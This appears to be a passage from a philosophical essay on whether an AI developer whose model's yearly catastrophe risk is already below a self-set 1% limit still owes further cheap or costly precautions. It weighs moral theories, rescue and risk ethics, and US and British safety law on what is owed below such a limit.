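*When Enough Is Not Enough* rejects thresholds for good results and for burden, and proposes a threshold for the ratio of good results to burden instead. Measuring the burden on Larkfield in money gives a ratio of 100 for the filter, 1.5 for programme A, 0.5 for programme B and 0.01 for the isolated hardware. If precautions were compulsory only at a ratio of at least one, Larkfield would owe the filter and A. But the answer can depend on how the company groups its options. A and B together remove $400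 million of harm at a cost of $400 million, a ratio of exactly one, so Larkfield would have to buy B as part of a package but not by itself. Judging each precaution separately avoids this problem and matches the idea of a marginal obligation.

The ratio avoids Bradley's objection because a free precaution always passes. But it doesn't use the 1% limit, and neither does the earlier rule of spending up to a dollar for each dollar of expected loss removed.

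It is also doubtful that a company needs the protection that satisficing offers. Satisficing was meant to keep morality from taking over a person's whole life. Larkfield isn't a person, and the $200 million for programme A would come from its shareholders, staff or customers, who might each lose only a little. Case argues in *Rethinking Demandingness* that satisficing consequentialism is no less demanding than maximising even for individuals. If he is right, satisficing doesn't solve the problem that was supposed to justify it.

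### Better and worse without a line

Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, thinks that consequentialists shouldn't look for a line between right and wrong acts. They judge an act by how much good it produces compared with the alternatives. Amounts of good come in degrees, so he sees no reason why rightness shouldn't too. On this scalar view, people have stronger reasons to do better acts, but no act is morally required.

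Larkfield's limit shows why a consequentialist might find it odd for a duty to end at a threshold. Reducing the risk from 1.01% to 0.99% removes $20 million of expected loss, and so does reducing it from 0.99% to 0.97%. If the duty ended at 1%, Larkfield would have to make the first reduction but could refuse the second.

On the scalar view, actions are only better or worse, so there is no duty that the limit could end. Changing the setting is better than leaving it alone, and adding the filter is nearly as good. Spending $10 billion on isolated hardware is worse than doing nothing if the money could do more good elsewhere. Neither the directors nor their critics can use this view to settle whether the directors have done their duty.

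Lawlor replies that we can derive an absolute from something that comes in degrees, as we do when we set a pass mark for an exam. He argues that Norcross can't justify the claim that any threshold would be arbitrary, and that getting rid of "ought" would make morality worse at guiding action. The point about guiding action seems right for safety work, since an engineer deciding whether to release a model needs more than the advice that less risk is better.

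Norcross (2020), in *Morality by degrees*, accepts that rules can be useful, since many people find it easier to follow simple commands than to weigh reasons of different strengths. Larkfield's 1% could be such a rule, but if that's why it exists, meeting it is no evidence that the reasons for further safety have weakened. *Degrees and Demands* takes the middle position that morality makes demands, but sometimes in degrees. Larkfield could then face a strong demand to change the setting and a weaker one to run programme A.

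### Acts beyond duty

In his 1958 essay "Saints and Heroes", J. O. Urmson argued that moral philosophers had not properly accounted for acts that are good and go beyond duty. Pybus's paper of the same title describes two of his examples. One man volunteers to give medical aid in a city full of plague, and another throws himself on a live grenade to save others. Each may feel morally bound to do it, but nobody else could demand it of him. Urmson treated duty as a minimum that people can require of one another, and that saints and heroes exceed.

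This account suits the directors because it includes a point past which further good acts are admirable but not owed. However, that point depends on how much the act would demand of the person who does it, which a safety limit doesn't measure. Changing a setting, for example, demands too little to count as heroic. Spending $200 million on programme A might be a great sacrifice for a company close to bankruptcy but an ordinary expense for a rich one. A precaution that would ruin Larkfield would be as great a sacrifice at 1.2% as at 0.8%, though at 1.2% the company would also have the option of withdrawing the model.

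Urmson's examples of acts beyond duty include small ones, such as being a little more generous or forgiving than fairness requires. If the danger came from a rival's model, Larkfield's filter might be a kindness of this sort. But the danger comes from Larkfield's own model, so the filter is harder to count as a kindness.

Immanuel Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties also leaves room for choice. A perfect duty, such as the duty not to make a lying promise, rules out specific acts. An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others, but leaves her some choice about what to do for it and how much. Interpreters disagree about whether she may often choose not to help so long as she helps sometimes, or needs a good reason each time she doesn't help.

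If safety is an imperfect duty, Larkfield could decline the filter this year because its engineers are busy with something more useful. But it could not refuse every further precaution just because it is below 1%, since it would then no longer have other people's safety as an end. The company has this latitude both above and below the limit, so meeting the limit doesn't create the latitude or turn it into permission to stop taking precautions.

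Larkfield also has duties that allow less latitude. If it promised the public to stay under 1%, keeping that promise is a perfect duty. Kantians usually regard the duty not to injure others as perfect too. If exposing people to a 0.8% chance of catastrophe counts as injuring them, the latitude of imperfect duties may not apply to Larkfield's case.

### Optional acts that must be done well

Suppose programme A goes beyond duty. Larkfield decides to spend the $200 million anyway, and its engineers then find another programme that would cut the chance to 0.3% for the same money. It seems strange that Larkfield is free to spend nothing but must choose the better programme if it spends anything.

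In Joe Horton's all-or-nothing problem, a building is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by can save one or both, but either way he will lose his arms. It is permissible for him to walk away, since he doesn't have to give up his arms. Saving only one would be wrong, because he could save the other without further harm to himself. But if he isn't going to save both, the only permissible choice left is to save neither, so it seems that he ought to walk away and let both children die, even though he was willing to save one.

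Horton answers that someone who is willing to lose his arms isn't permitted to walk away. He ought to save both children, and if he won't, he ought to do the next best thing and save one. Gordon-Solmon (2020) argues that the passer-by's only excuse is a special permission to protect his arms, so once he has given them up, nothing excuses leaving the other child.

*Supererogation and Conditional Obligation* starts from the same verdicts about a rescue that costs the rescuer's legs, but Horton's advice to do the next best thing can look too strict. If only one stranger were in the building, nobody would have to lose their legs to save him. It would be odd if the presence of a second stranger, whom the rescuer has already decided not to save, made it compulsory to save the first. On this view, someone who won't save both may save one or neither.

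In *Effective altruism for everyone*, Horton and Pummer (2017) generalise from such cases to a principle called Costless Good, according to which it is wrong to bear a cost to promote one good when one could promote a greater good at the same cost. They admit that this is controversial and offer Costless Aid as a less controversial fallback. If Costless Good is true, Larkfield must choose the programme that gets to 0.3%. If it won't, critics should be careful how they respond, because a public that condemns A but forgives developers who spend nothing gives Larkfield a reason to spend nothing.

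Sinclair (2018), in *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?*, accepts such conditional duties where people have a claim to be helped, but not for benefits beyond their claims. If people have a claim only to have the chance brought below 1%, Larkfield has already satisfied it and may choose either programme. If they have a claim to every reduction Larkfield could make without much trouble, the conditional duty remains. So the directors can't draw their conclusion from Sinclair's argument unless they show that the claim stops at the 1% limit.

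### Whoever builds must take the cheap precaution

All this suggests that AI developers don't have to build this model, but any who do must take the cheap extra precaution. Costless Good isn't enough to establish this rule, because it covers only choices with equal costs. It requires the free setting but doesn't apply to the filter, which costs another $1 million.

Suppose that saving the second child would give the passer-by a twisted ankle on top of his lost arms. He still has to save her, because a twisted ankle wouldn't have excused leaving her if she had been alone in the building. He may stop at one child only if the extra injury would excuse him by itself, as losing his legs would.

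For Larkfield, the question is whether saving $1 million would be a good enough reason to leave people exposed to $100 million of expected loss. It almost certainly wouldn't be, so Larkfield is obliged to use the filter. Saving $10 billion very likely would be a good enough reason, so Larkfield isn't obliged to use the isolated hardware. The rule about cheap precautions therefore needs a premise about which costs excuse a developer from taking a precaution. The rescue cases support such a premise only for very low or very high costs, so they don't settle the case of programme A.

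The rule is also stronger for building a model than for rescuing someone, because a developer that doesn't build the model exposes nobody to its dangers. Telling the passer-by to walk away from the building was absurd because both children would die. But it makes good sense to tell Larkfield not to build the model if it won't install the filter, unless people would be better off with the unfiltered version than with none.

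*Puzzling Conditional Obligations*, a 2021 post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, explains when conditional duties make sense. One natural way to think of a promise is that breaking it is bad, but keeping it is no better than never having made it. If keeping it were positively good, people would have a reason to make promises in order to keep them. The post calls the duty of rich people to give to charity puzzling because giving is good in itself, so people have as much reason to become rich in order to give as they have to give once they are rich.

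The duty to take precautions works more like the duty to keep a promise. Building the model without the filter is bad, but the filter only removes a danger that Larkfield created by building the model. Nobody has a reason to build a dangerous model in order to make it safer. If the model would help hospitals, that may be a reason to build it, but that reason comes from the hospitals' patients, not from the filter. A commenter on the post preferred to treat a conditional duty as a negative one, a duty not to meet the condition without doing what it calls for. Larkfield's duty would then be not to run the model without the filter, which it could satisfy by installing the filter or withdrawing the model.

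### Which accounts would let the duty end

These are the answers under each account for a developer at 0.8%. The row on fading priority assumes that developers have a duty to take precautions that are worth their cost.

| Account | Free setting | $1 million filter | $10 billion hardware | Effect of meeting the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough safety, with nothing owed beyond it | Optional | Optional | Optional | Duty ends |
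| Good enough results, as an absolute level | Optional | Optional | Optional | Duty ends |
| Priority that fades to zero at the threshold | Required | Required | Not required | Duty weakens |
| Ratio of benefit to burden | Required | Required | Not required | None |
| Scalar view | Better | Better | Probably worse | None, as there is no duty |
| Acts beyond duty because of their cost | Required | Very likely required | Optional | None |
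| Imperfect duty | Hard to refuse | Some latitude | Optional | None |
| Conditional duty | Required | Required | Not required | Ends the duty only if people's claims stop at 1% |

The accounts that end the duty at 1% all allow Larkfield to refuse a free precaution. Their defenders could make an exception for precautions that cost nothing, but it is hard to believe that a duty to remove $100 million of expected loss would be canceled if changing the setting cost one dollar, or two. Once the exception extends to cheap precautions, what Larkfield owes depends on how a precaution's cost compares with its benefit.

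The limit could still affect how much a developer must spend, as Shields's idea of a shift would allow. Suppose a developer above 1% must spend up to a dollar for each dollar of expected loss it can remove, while a developer below 1% must spend only up to 50 cents. Programme A costs about 67 cents per dollar removed, so Larkfield would have to run it if it were above the limit but may refuse it at 0.8%. The filter costs one cent per dollar removed, so Larkfield would have to install it whether it was above or below the limit.

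## Duties to help and duties not to endanger

Larkfield created the danger that its filter and programme A would reduce, whereas the passer-by at the collapsing building had done nothing to endanger the children. Larkfield's directors overlook this difference when they argue that the company has already spent $2 billion on safety, which is a great deal to give, and that nobody can demand more. Philosophers have defended similar limits on what people owe to strangers in need, but it isn't obvious that those limits also apply to someone who endangers others.

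### Limits on the duty to rescue

Much of the debate goes back to *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), in which Singer asked what people in rich countries owed to nine million refugees from East Bengal. He argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. A milder version covers only very bad things that we can prevent without sacrificing anything morally significant. For example, someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than the child's life. Singer thinks the duty is the same if the child is ten thousand miles away, or if millions of other people could help and don't.

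Singer also rejects the idea that each person owes only a fair share. The relief fund would have enough for the refugees if everyone in his position gave £5, but most people won't, so if he gave another £5 it would still prevent suffering.

Even the milder principle is very demanding because it applies again after every donation. A person who has given $200 to save one child can give another $200 to save the next, whose need is just as great.

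Timmerman objects in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* that people imagine the pond as a rare emergency. In his example, hackers take $200 from Lisa's bank account every five minutes until she reaches her bank. On the way she passes hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child who would take five minutes to rescue. Eight hours of rescues would save 96 children and cost her $19,200. She faces the same situation every day for the rest of her life.

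Singer's principle would let Lisa keep little more than she needs to stay healthy. Timmerman thinks she may stop early at least once in 80 years, say to see a play, and a single exception makes the principle false. A committed consequentialist would deny that she may, but Timmerman is addressing people who accept the duty at the single pond without being consequentialists. The objection that intuitions about such odd cases are unreliable would also apply to the intuition about the single pond. Timmerman doesn't say how many children Lisa must save, though he is inclined to think it is a great many.

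Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, tries to explain why someone like Lisa is permitted to stop. He distinguishes two ways to work out what a helper owes. The iterative approach treats each person in need as if they were the first, so only the cost of the next rescue counts. The aggregative approach counts the total cost of all the rescues to the helper. Saving the five-hundredth child costs Lisa $200, just as saving the first did, but only the aggregative approach includes what she spent on the other 499.

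Cullity's argument for the aggregative approach starts from the reason we should save people at all. A drowning man has an interest in living because of what his life contains, such as friendships and projects. Cullity holds that someone's interest in a thing can't oblige others to help him get it if it would be wrong for him to have it. So if we must save the man for the sake of his friendships and projects, it can't be wrong for him to pursue them, or for us to pursue ours. The iterative approach implies that it is wrong, since the time and money could almost always save someone else. It therefore undermines the reason for rescuing anyone. He concludes that helpers may refuse once their total sacrifice would be so great that other people could have a duty to help them avoid it.

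Brand-Ballard, reviewing Cullity's book *The Moral Demands of Affluence* under the same title, isn't persuaded. Suppose a man drops a bag of diamonds in a river, some his own and some stolen. His interest in his own diamonds is still some reason to fish out the bag, even if the theft is a stronger reason not to. In the same way, a drowning man's friendships could be a reason to save him even if he ought to have given more of his time to charity. Letting him drown would also do nothing for charity. If Brand-Ballard is right, Cullity hasn't shown that the duty to help has a limit, so Larkfield's directors would need another argument for the limit they want to borrow.

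### Two people who have spent the same

The directors reason that anyone who has given a great deal may refuse to give more, that Larkfield has given a great deal, and that it may therefore refuse programme A.

Ruth and Sam have each spent $50,000 over ten years on keeping strangers alive. Ruth runs a rescue boat off a dangerous beach near her home. Sam built a dam in the hills above a village to create a private fishing lake, and he spent his money strengthening it. Each now learns of a way to save one more life, on average, for $500. A new part would keep Ruth's boat running through the winter, when she expects to save one swimmer. A valve would remove a 10% chance that Sam's dam bursts and kills ten villagers.

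Ruth may be able to refuse. If she paid for every rescue she could, she would have nothing left for her own life, and people would still be drowning off other beaches. Sam would sound ridiculous if he told the villagers that he had already given them $50,000, because they would have been at least as safe without his money if he had never built the dam.

Ruth's spending made the swimmers better off, whereas Sam's only removed part of a danger that he had added. Sam can also end his need for precautions by draining the lake, but Ruth can't stop swimmers from needing rescue. The demands on a rescuer are potentially endless because they depend on how much need there is in the world, while the demands on Sam depend on how many dams he chooses to keep.

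Sam's past spending can still affect what he owes by lowering the remaining risk, but it doesn't count as credit. If it had made the dam so strong that the valve would remove only a one-in-a-million chance of the same disaster, the valve would cost $50 million per life saved on average, and he could reasonably leave it out. So could a neighbour who had spent nothing on a dam that was equally strong because it stood on better rock. Larkfield's $2 billion may explain how the chance came down to 0.8%, but whether the company owes programme A depends on what the programme would cost and achieve now.

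According to Brand-Ballard, Cullity thinks that even a rescuer's past help is no reason against helping the next person. On this view, she may refuse because it is reasonable to have a policy that leaves room for a life of her own, not because she has already done enough.

However, Cullity applies the same kind of limit to duties not to interfere with other people. It is reasonable to forbid people to race through busy streets, make deafening noise all night or release toxic chemicals into the water supply, since these rules restrict them little and protect others a great deal. But ordinary driving also restricts people who are very sensitive to exhaust fumes, and people who hate crowds stay indoors because the streets are crowded. Giving up any one activity that affects others in this way would be a small loss, but giving up all of them would leave people with very little freedom. He concludes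 that people may consider the total restriction here too, so a person who affects others badly can sometimes cite the total burden of avoiding all such effects.

Larkfield would find it hard to use this argument because, as with satisficing, the limit protects people, not companies. Its engineers could pursue their careers just as well with programme A in place. A model that might kill thousands of people also seems closer to chemicals in the water supply than to an ordinary car.

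The contrast between Ruth and Sam weakens if Sam can't stop. Draining the lake might flood the village, just as a developer that has published its model for anyone to download can't take back the copies. Sam would then face open-ended costs, as Ruth does, and at some point he might be entitled to help with them. It is much less clear that he could ever refuse to install a $500 valve, because he chose to build the dam.

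Larkfield may also have duties like Ruth's. If it pays to protect hospitals against criminals who don't use its model, it can say at some point that it has done enough. But that spending doesn't reduce its duty to the people its own model endangers.

### Wronging people by exposing them to risk

Sam's dam may never burst. There is about a 92% chance that Larkfield's incident will not happen in the next ten years, and if it doesn't, it is unclear what anyone could complain about. Until recently, moral philosophers did not treat such cases systematically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), they conventionally judged acts with known results and left uncertainty to decision theory. Judith Jarvis Thomson took up the ethics of risk in her essay "Imposing Risks". A central problem is whether exposing someone to a risk can wrong her even if she is never harmed.

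If only harm wrongs people, Sam does the villagers no wrong in any year when the dam holds. That is hard to accept, because they would have a complaint as soon as they learned about the missing valve. But a right against every risk would forbid nearly everything, since even driving to the shops slightly endangers every pedestrian on the way. Fried (2015) raises this problem in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* for theories that refuse to add up harms and benefits across people. She argues that many of their principles are aggregation under another name, and that the rest work only for a few odd cases and would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct.

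Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, proposes that everyone has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic might qualify, because most people who face danger from other people's cars also travel or receive goods by road.

On Hansson's view, to justify a 0.8% risk, Larkfield has to show that the people at risk gain from a system that treats them fairly, not just that the world gains more than it loses. If a legislature had set the 1% limit for every developer, along with compensation for victims and wide access to the benefits, a developer that met it might be entitled to run its model at 0.8%. A limit that Larkfield picked for itself would justify much less, since a company can't make a system fair by obeying its own rule. Even under the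 legislature's limit, people at risk could ask why a system meant to benefit them lets Larkfield skip a cheap precaution like the filter.

Johann Frick's view makes some risks easier to justify. Frick is a contractualist, which means he thinks an act is right if we can justify it to each person, comparing individual complaints instead of adding them up. He holds that the strength of a complaint about a risk depends on what the person could expect beforehand (*ex ante*). Rüger (2018) illustrates this in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

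The second vaccine would leave about 1,000 children dead. Someone who judges by the outcome would choose the first, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick judges by each child's prospects beforehand, so he would choose the second. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child can expect 8 from the first vaccine and 9.99 from the second.

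Rüger objects that this view gives too much weight to our not knowing who will suffer. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will either fire at the one weak box and kill the hostage inside, or fire at the other 25 and leave those hostages disfigured, at 9.5 on the same scale. If we can see that a woman called Zeta is in the weak box, then on Frick's view we should spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage can expect about 9.62 if the villain fires at the weak box and 9.52 if he fires at the others, so on the same view we should let the person in the weak box die. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should change what we ought to do.

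Suppose Larkfield's incident would kill 100,000 people at random out of the world's 8 billion. If the incident has a 0.8% chance of happening each year, each person's chance of dying in it is one in ten million a year. By Frick's standard, Larkfield could justify that risk to each person by offering her a very small benefit. If Rüger is right, this standard is too lenient, because the deaths are no less serious when nobody can predict who will die. The comparison between Larkfield and the villain isn't exact, since the villain is sure to hurt someone and Larkfield probably won't.

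*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents a dilemma between basing objections on actual outcomes, which makes most public policies hard to justify, and basing them only on expectations, which may amount to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints according to the objective risk of harm instead of how likely the harm seems on the evidence. On this view, if Larkfield's model contained a flaw that was bound to cause the incident, the 0.8% would only reflect the company's ignorance of the flaw, and the victims' complaints would get little or no discount.

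### Risks small enough to ignore

A person who learned that Larkfield's model gave her a one-in-ten-million chance of dying this year might ignore it. Smith, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, notes that people commonly ignore small risks, such as the risk of a fatal car accident. Risk managers call such risks *de minimis*, from a Latin maxim that the law doesn't concern itself with trifles. If Larkfield's risk were *de minimis*, the directors could say they needn't reduce it.

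It is hard to say how small a risk must be before a developer may ignore it. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) discusses several proposals. A fixed limit of one in a million over a lifetime is arbitrary, since a risk of 1.00001 in a million is hardly different. Ignoring any risk no greater than those found in nature would mean ignoring radon, a natural gas that causes lung cancer. Ignoring a risk when nobody could later establish whether it had caused harm would mean treating equally deadly substances differently. A substance that raises the chance of death from 10% to 10.5% is just as deadly as one that raises it from zero to 0.5%, but the deaths it causes are much harder to detect. Under this last proposal, Larkfield could more easily ignore its model's contribution to cyberattacks if attacks were already common.

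Their main objection is that a small chance matters more when more people face it. A seemingly trivial one-in-a-trillion risk of death would cause 100 million deaths on average in a population of 10<sup>20</sup> people. If officials apply a cut-off to each town separately, every town may ignore a risk that is almost sure to kill someone in the country. If they apply it to the whole population over time, they have to know what other risks people will face in future, which nobody can know.

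Larkfield's yearly risk of one in ten million per person still means an average of 800 deaths a year worldwide, though most years would have none and the deaths would come all at once. If ten such developers ran their models, the chance of at least one incident would be about 7.7% in any one year and 98% over fifty years, even though each developer could call the yearly risk to any one person negligible.

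This doesn't mean that Larkfield must eliminate every small risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. A patient may accept even a high risk of side effects from a medicine after comparing it with the benefits, but someone who ignores a risk leaves it out of the comparison.

Lazar raises a puzzle about repeated risks. It seems right to spare a huge number of people a headache rather than avert a tiny risk of one death. Anyone who makes that choice often enough will eventually let someone die, but if that made the choice wrong, many ordinary activities would be wrong too. Larkfield's directors therefore have to count small risks because they add up, but may still find some worth taking.

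There is also a practical defence of ignoring small risks. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) reply to Aven and Seif, who call the principle a useful perspective for handling risk in practice. It might well be useful to an engineer with a thousand possible faults to check in a week. Larkfield's directors don't have that excuse for refusing programme A, because their engineers have already worked out what it would achieve.

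### What people lose by waiting

The directors' stronger argument is that further precautions can delay something people need. The hospitals discussed earlier want a new version of Larkfield's model for diagnosis. If it would save 2,000 lives a year and programme A delays it by six months, 1,000 patients will die who could have lived.

Programme A cuts the yearly chance of the incident by 0.3 percentage points, which prevents an average of 300 deaths a year. Suppose the old version stays in use during the delay and is as dangerous as the new one, and that Larkfield will replace the new version two years from now. Programme A would then protect people for eighteen months and prevent 450 deaths on average, compared with 1,000 deaths from the delay. It would have to protect people for about three years and four months to prevent 1,000 deaths on average.

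This argument can appeal even to the people Larkfield puts at risk. If everyone is equally likely to need the hospitals, skipping programme A improves each person's chance of survival. Frick's view would then support skipping it, and Larkfield might also satisfy Hansson's condition that the system work to the advantage of those at risk. Unlike the appeal to past spending, the argument also works for someone who created the danger. The villagers below Sam's dam might prefer that he leave it unrepaired if the repair would cut off their drinking water for a year.

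But this argument covers only precautions that delay or displace something valuable. Larkfield's free setting delays nothing, and the $1 million filter needn't either. The argument also doesn't depend on the 1% limit. Cutting the chance from 1.5% to 1.2% would prevent 300 deaths a year, the same as an equal cut below the limit, so if the loss to patients outweighs the gain below the limit, it would also outweigh an equal gain above the limit. The hospitals may give Larkfield a good reason to skip programme A, but Larkfield would have had the same reason before it met the standard.

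### Consent, distribution and irreversible harm

Nobody asked the people at risk whether they accepted this exchange. A surgeon can't operate on a competent adult without permission just because the operation would probably help. People may also doubt the 0.8% estimate. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that, for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk.

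But Larkfield can't ask 8 billion people for consent, and if it needed everyone's, a single refusal would stop it. The same rule would forbid running the model at 0.5%, after programme A, so it is an objection to running the model at all. The patients who would die during the delay haven't agreed to wait, either. Consent is a better reason to have someone other than Larkfield, such as an elected legislature, decide.

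The benefits and the risks may also go to different people. *Risk Ethics* objects that if we only maximise expected value, a large enough advantage to one person can justify any disadvantage to another. Suppose only 1 billion people have access to the hospitals that would use the new version. Each of them loses a one-in-a-million chance of being saved because of the delay, while programme A would reduce their risk by only about one in 18 million. The other 7 billion get nothing from an early release and lose the protection of programme A, so Larkfield can't tell them that it skipped the programme for their own good.

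However, programme A isn't the only remedy for an unfair distribution. Larkfield could make the new version available to hospitals everywhere, which might make an early release better for everyone. It could also promise to compensate victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that *ex ante* contractualism can't explain why victims of risky but socially beneficial practices should receive compensation. If so, Larkfield may still owe victims something even if the risk was in their interest beforehand.

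The distribution of harm can also count in favour of an early release. If the hospitals have a list of 1,000 patients who will die without the new version, each of them has a far stronger individual complaint than anyone who faces a slightly higher risk of the incident. On Frick's view, we should save these patients even if programme A would prevent 5,000 deaths instead of 450. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people instead of certain harm to a few. On that view, programme A might be right if it prevented 5,000 deaths, but if it prevented 450, it would save fewer people than the early release.

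Finally, Larkfield can release the new version later if it waits, but it can't undo a catastrophe. This is a good reason to wait if its engineers expect to learn something in the next six months that could change the decision. It is a weaker reason to treat deaths in the incident as worse than deaths from the delay, because both are irreversible. The incident would be different if it destroyed something that society could never rebuild, but it would leave nearly everyone alive and able to change course. If the danger were human extinction, the same cut of 0.3 percentage points would prevent an average of 24 million deaths a year among people now alive. That would outweigh 1,000 deaths from the delay, even without counting the future generations who would never exist.

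## What regulators require when risk is already below the limit

Whether the law would require Larkfield to run programme A depends on which industry's law applied. Legislators and courts disagree about what operators of factories, mines and reactors, and makers of medical devices, must do once a risk is fairly low. US workplace law lets the regulator tighten a limit only if the remaining risk is significant. British safety law requires any further precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. European law on medical devices requires manufacturers to reduce even acceptable risks as far as possible.

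### Benzene and significant risk

In 1978, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many industrial chemicals, causes leukaemia at high doses. OSHA had very little evidence about doses below ten parts per million, but its general policy for substances that cause cancer was to assume that no dose was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could meet without being ruined.

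In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit. Justice Stevens, who wrote the leading opinion, reasoned that a workplace is unsafe only if it exposes workers to a significant risk. Driving a car carries some risk, he noted, but few people would call it unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find a significant risk before it could tighten the limit.

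OSHA had made no such finding. It estimated that the new limit would reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers and cost industry about $266 million in equipment, at least $187 million in the first year of operation, and $34 million a year after that. An industry witness calculated that the limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years. OSHA rejected that estimate but did not offer its own.

Stevens said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. He left the agency to choose the point between them where significance begins. That choice depends partly on the period over which the risk is counted. Two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers is a risk of one in 90,000 per worker per year, but one in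 2,000 over a 45-year working life, which is half the risk in the petrol example.

The Court left open whether OSHA must also weigh costs against benefits once it has found a significant risk. The following year, in a case about cotton dust, it upheld a standard that OSHA had set without weighing them. Together, the two decisions mean that what a regulator can require changes sharply once a risk counts as significant. Suppose they applied to Larkfield, and a 1% chance marked the start of significant risk. At 1.2%, a regulator could require any feasible programme that brought the chance down to 1%, even one costing $10 billion. But it couldn't tighten the limit to make Larkfield change the setting if the chance were already 0.8%, even though the change would be free.

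This rule gives Larkfield's directors only limited support. The decision restricts what an agency may impose and doesn't address an employer's moral obligations. It also allows agencies to require continued checks. Stevens noted that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests below the exposure limit, which would show whether it had set the limit too high. The same reasoning appears in a later dispute over cottonseed mills, described by the U.S. Department of Justice. The Labor Secretary found too little evidence of significant risk to justify lower exposure limits, but the medical experts unanimously recommended health checks for the workers, partly to find out how large the risk was.

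The decision's reasoning also had narrow support. Only four of the nine justices joined most of the opinion, only three joined the part that put the burden of proof on OSHA, and four dissented. OSHA eventually did the risk assessment that the Court wanted and brought in the limit of one part per million in 1987, nine years after first trying to impose it. That delay for workers is a real drawback of making a regulator prove that a risk is significant before it can act.

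### Reasonably practicable precautions

British law puts the burden of proof on the company. In the main case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a fall in a mine had killed a worker, and the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it would have been reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of the mine road. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The mine owner has done its duty if it can show a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

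The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, has built a detailed system on this case. The HSE tells its inspectors that if several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. Inspectors must ignore a company's ability to pay, because they have to treat rich and poor firms alike. A company also can't defend a practice by showing that its whole industry follows it, since a universal practice may still be a bad one.

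Risk limits mark the boundaries between three bands of risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives figures for these boundaries as a person's yearly chance of death, and presents them as guidelines that inspectors should apply with common sense.

| Band | Workers | Members of the public | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
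| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Still take any reasonably practicable precaution, though HSE rarely presses for more |

Koessler and colleagues described the middle band, which lies between two limits. The lowest band is more relevant to Larkfield's directors, because a company in it has met even the stricter limit. HSE regards risks in this band as insignificant and adequately controlled, but the legal duty still applies to them. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered sites with major accident hazards and has since been withdrawn, was more lenient. It assumed that a company in the lowest band that followed good practice had nothing more to do, although it should at least consider obvious and cheap measures. A British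 company in this band may therefore hear nothing from its inspector but still have a duty that a court could enforce.

The duty also prevents companies from giving up safety they have already achieved. Suppose Larkfield could save $50 million a year by dropping a safeguard. Dropping it would raise the chance of the incident from 0.8% to 0.95% and add $150 million a year in expected loss. A rule that only required the risk to be below 1% would allow this. Under HSE's approach, a company may relax its precautions only if the risk would still be as low as reasonably practicable, so Larkfield would have to keep the safeguard.

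### How gross a disproportion must be

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns Asquith's weighing of cost against risk into a calculation. The company divides the cost of a precaution by its benefit, and may refuse the precaution if the result is larger than a number called the disproportion factor. HSE gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, and has a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year. Over the plant's 25 years, eliminating the explosion would be worth about £9,300 in deaths and injuries avoided. HSE considers a factor above ten unlikely, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

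No court has fixed the factor. According to the HSE, its nuclear inspectors started from figures put in 1987 to a public inquiry about the Sizewell B power station: up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public, and ten for high risks to the public. The factor rises with the risk because Lord Justice Tucker said in *Edwards* that cost should count for less when the risk is greater.

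The ratio of cost to benefit is about 0.67 for programme A and 2 for programme B. Larkfield would have to run A with any of these factors. It could refuse B if the factor were one, but would have to run it if the factor were three. The $10 billion hardware has a ratio of 100, so Larkfield could refuse it even if the factor were ten.

HSE's system could therefore produce the weakening that Shields's idea of a shift would allow. Larkfield might face a factor of ten when its risk is high and two when it is low. It would have to spend less per dollar of benefit as it became safer, but the change would be gradual. A factor of two would still require B.

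HSE warns that the figures in such calculations may be wrong by a factor of three or more. If a precaution fails the test by less than that, the company hasn't shown convincingly that it may refuse it, unless it used cautious figures. Even under the most lenient factor, which is one, programme B fails by only two to one, so Larkfield would need good evidence for its estimates to refuse it.

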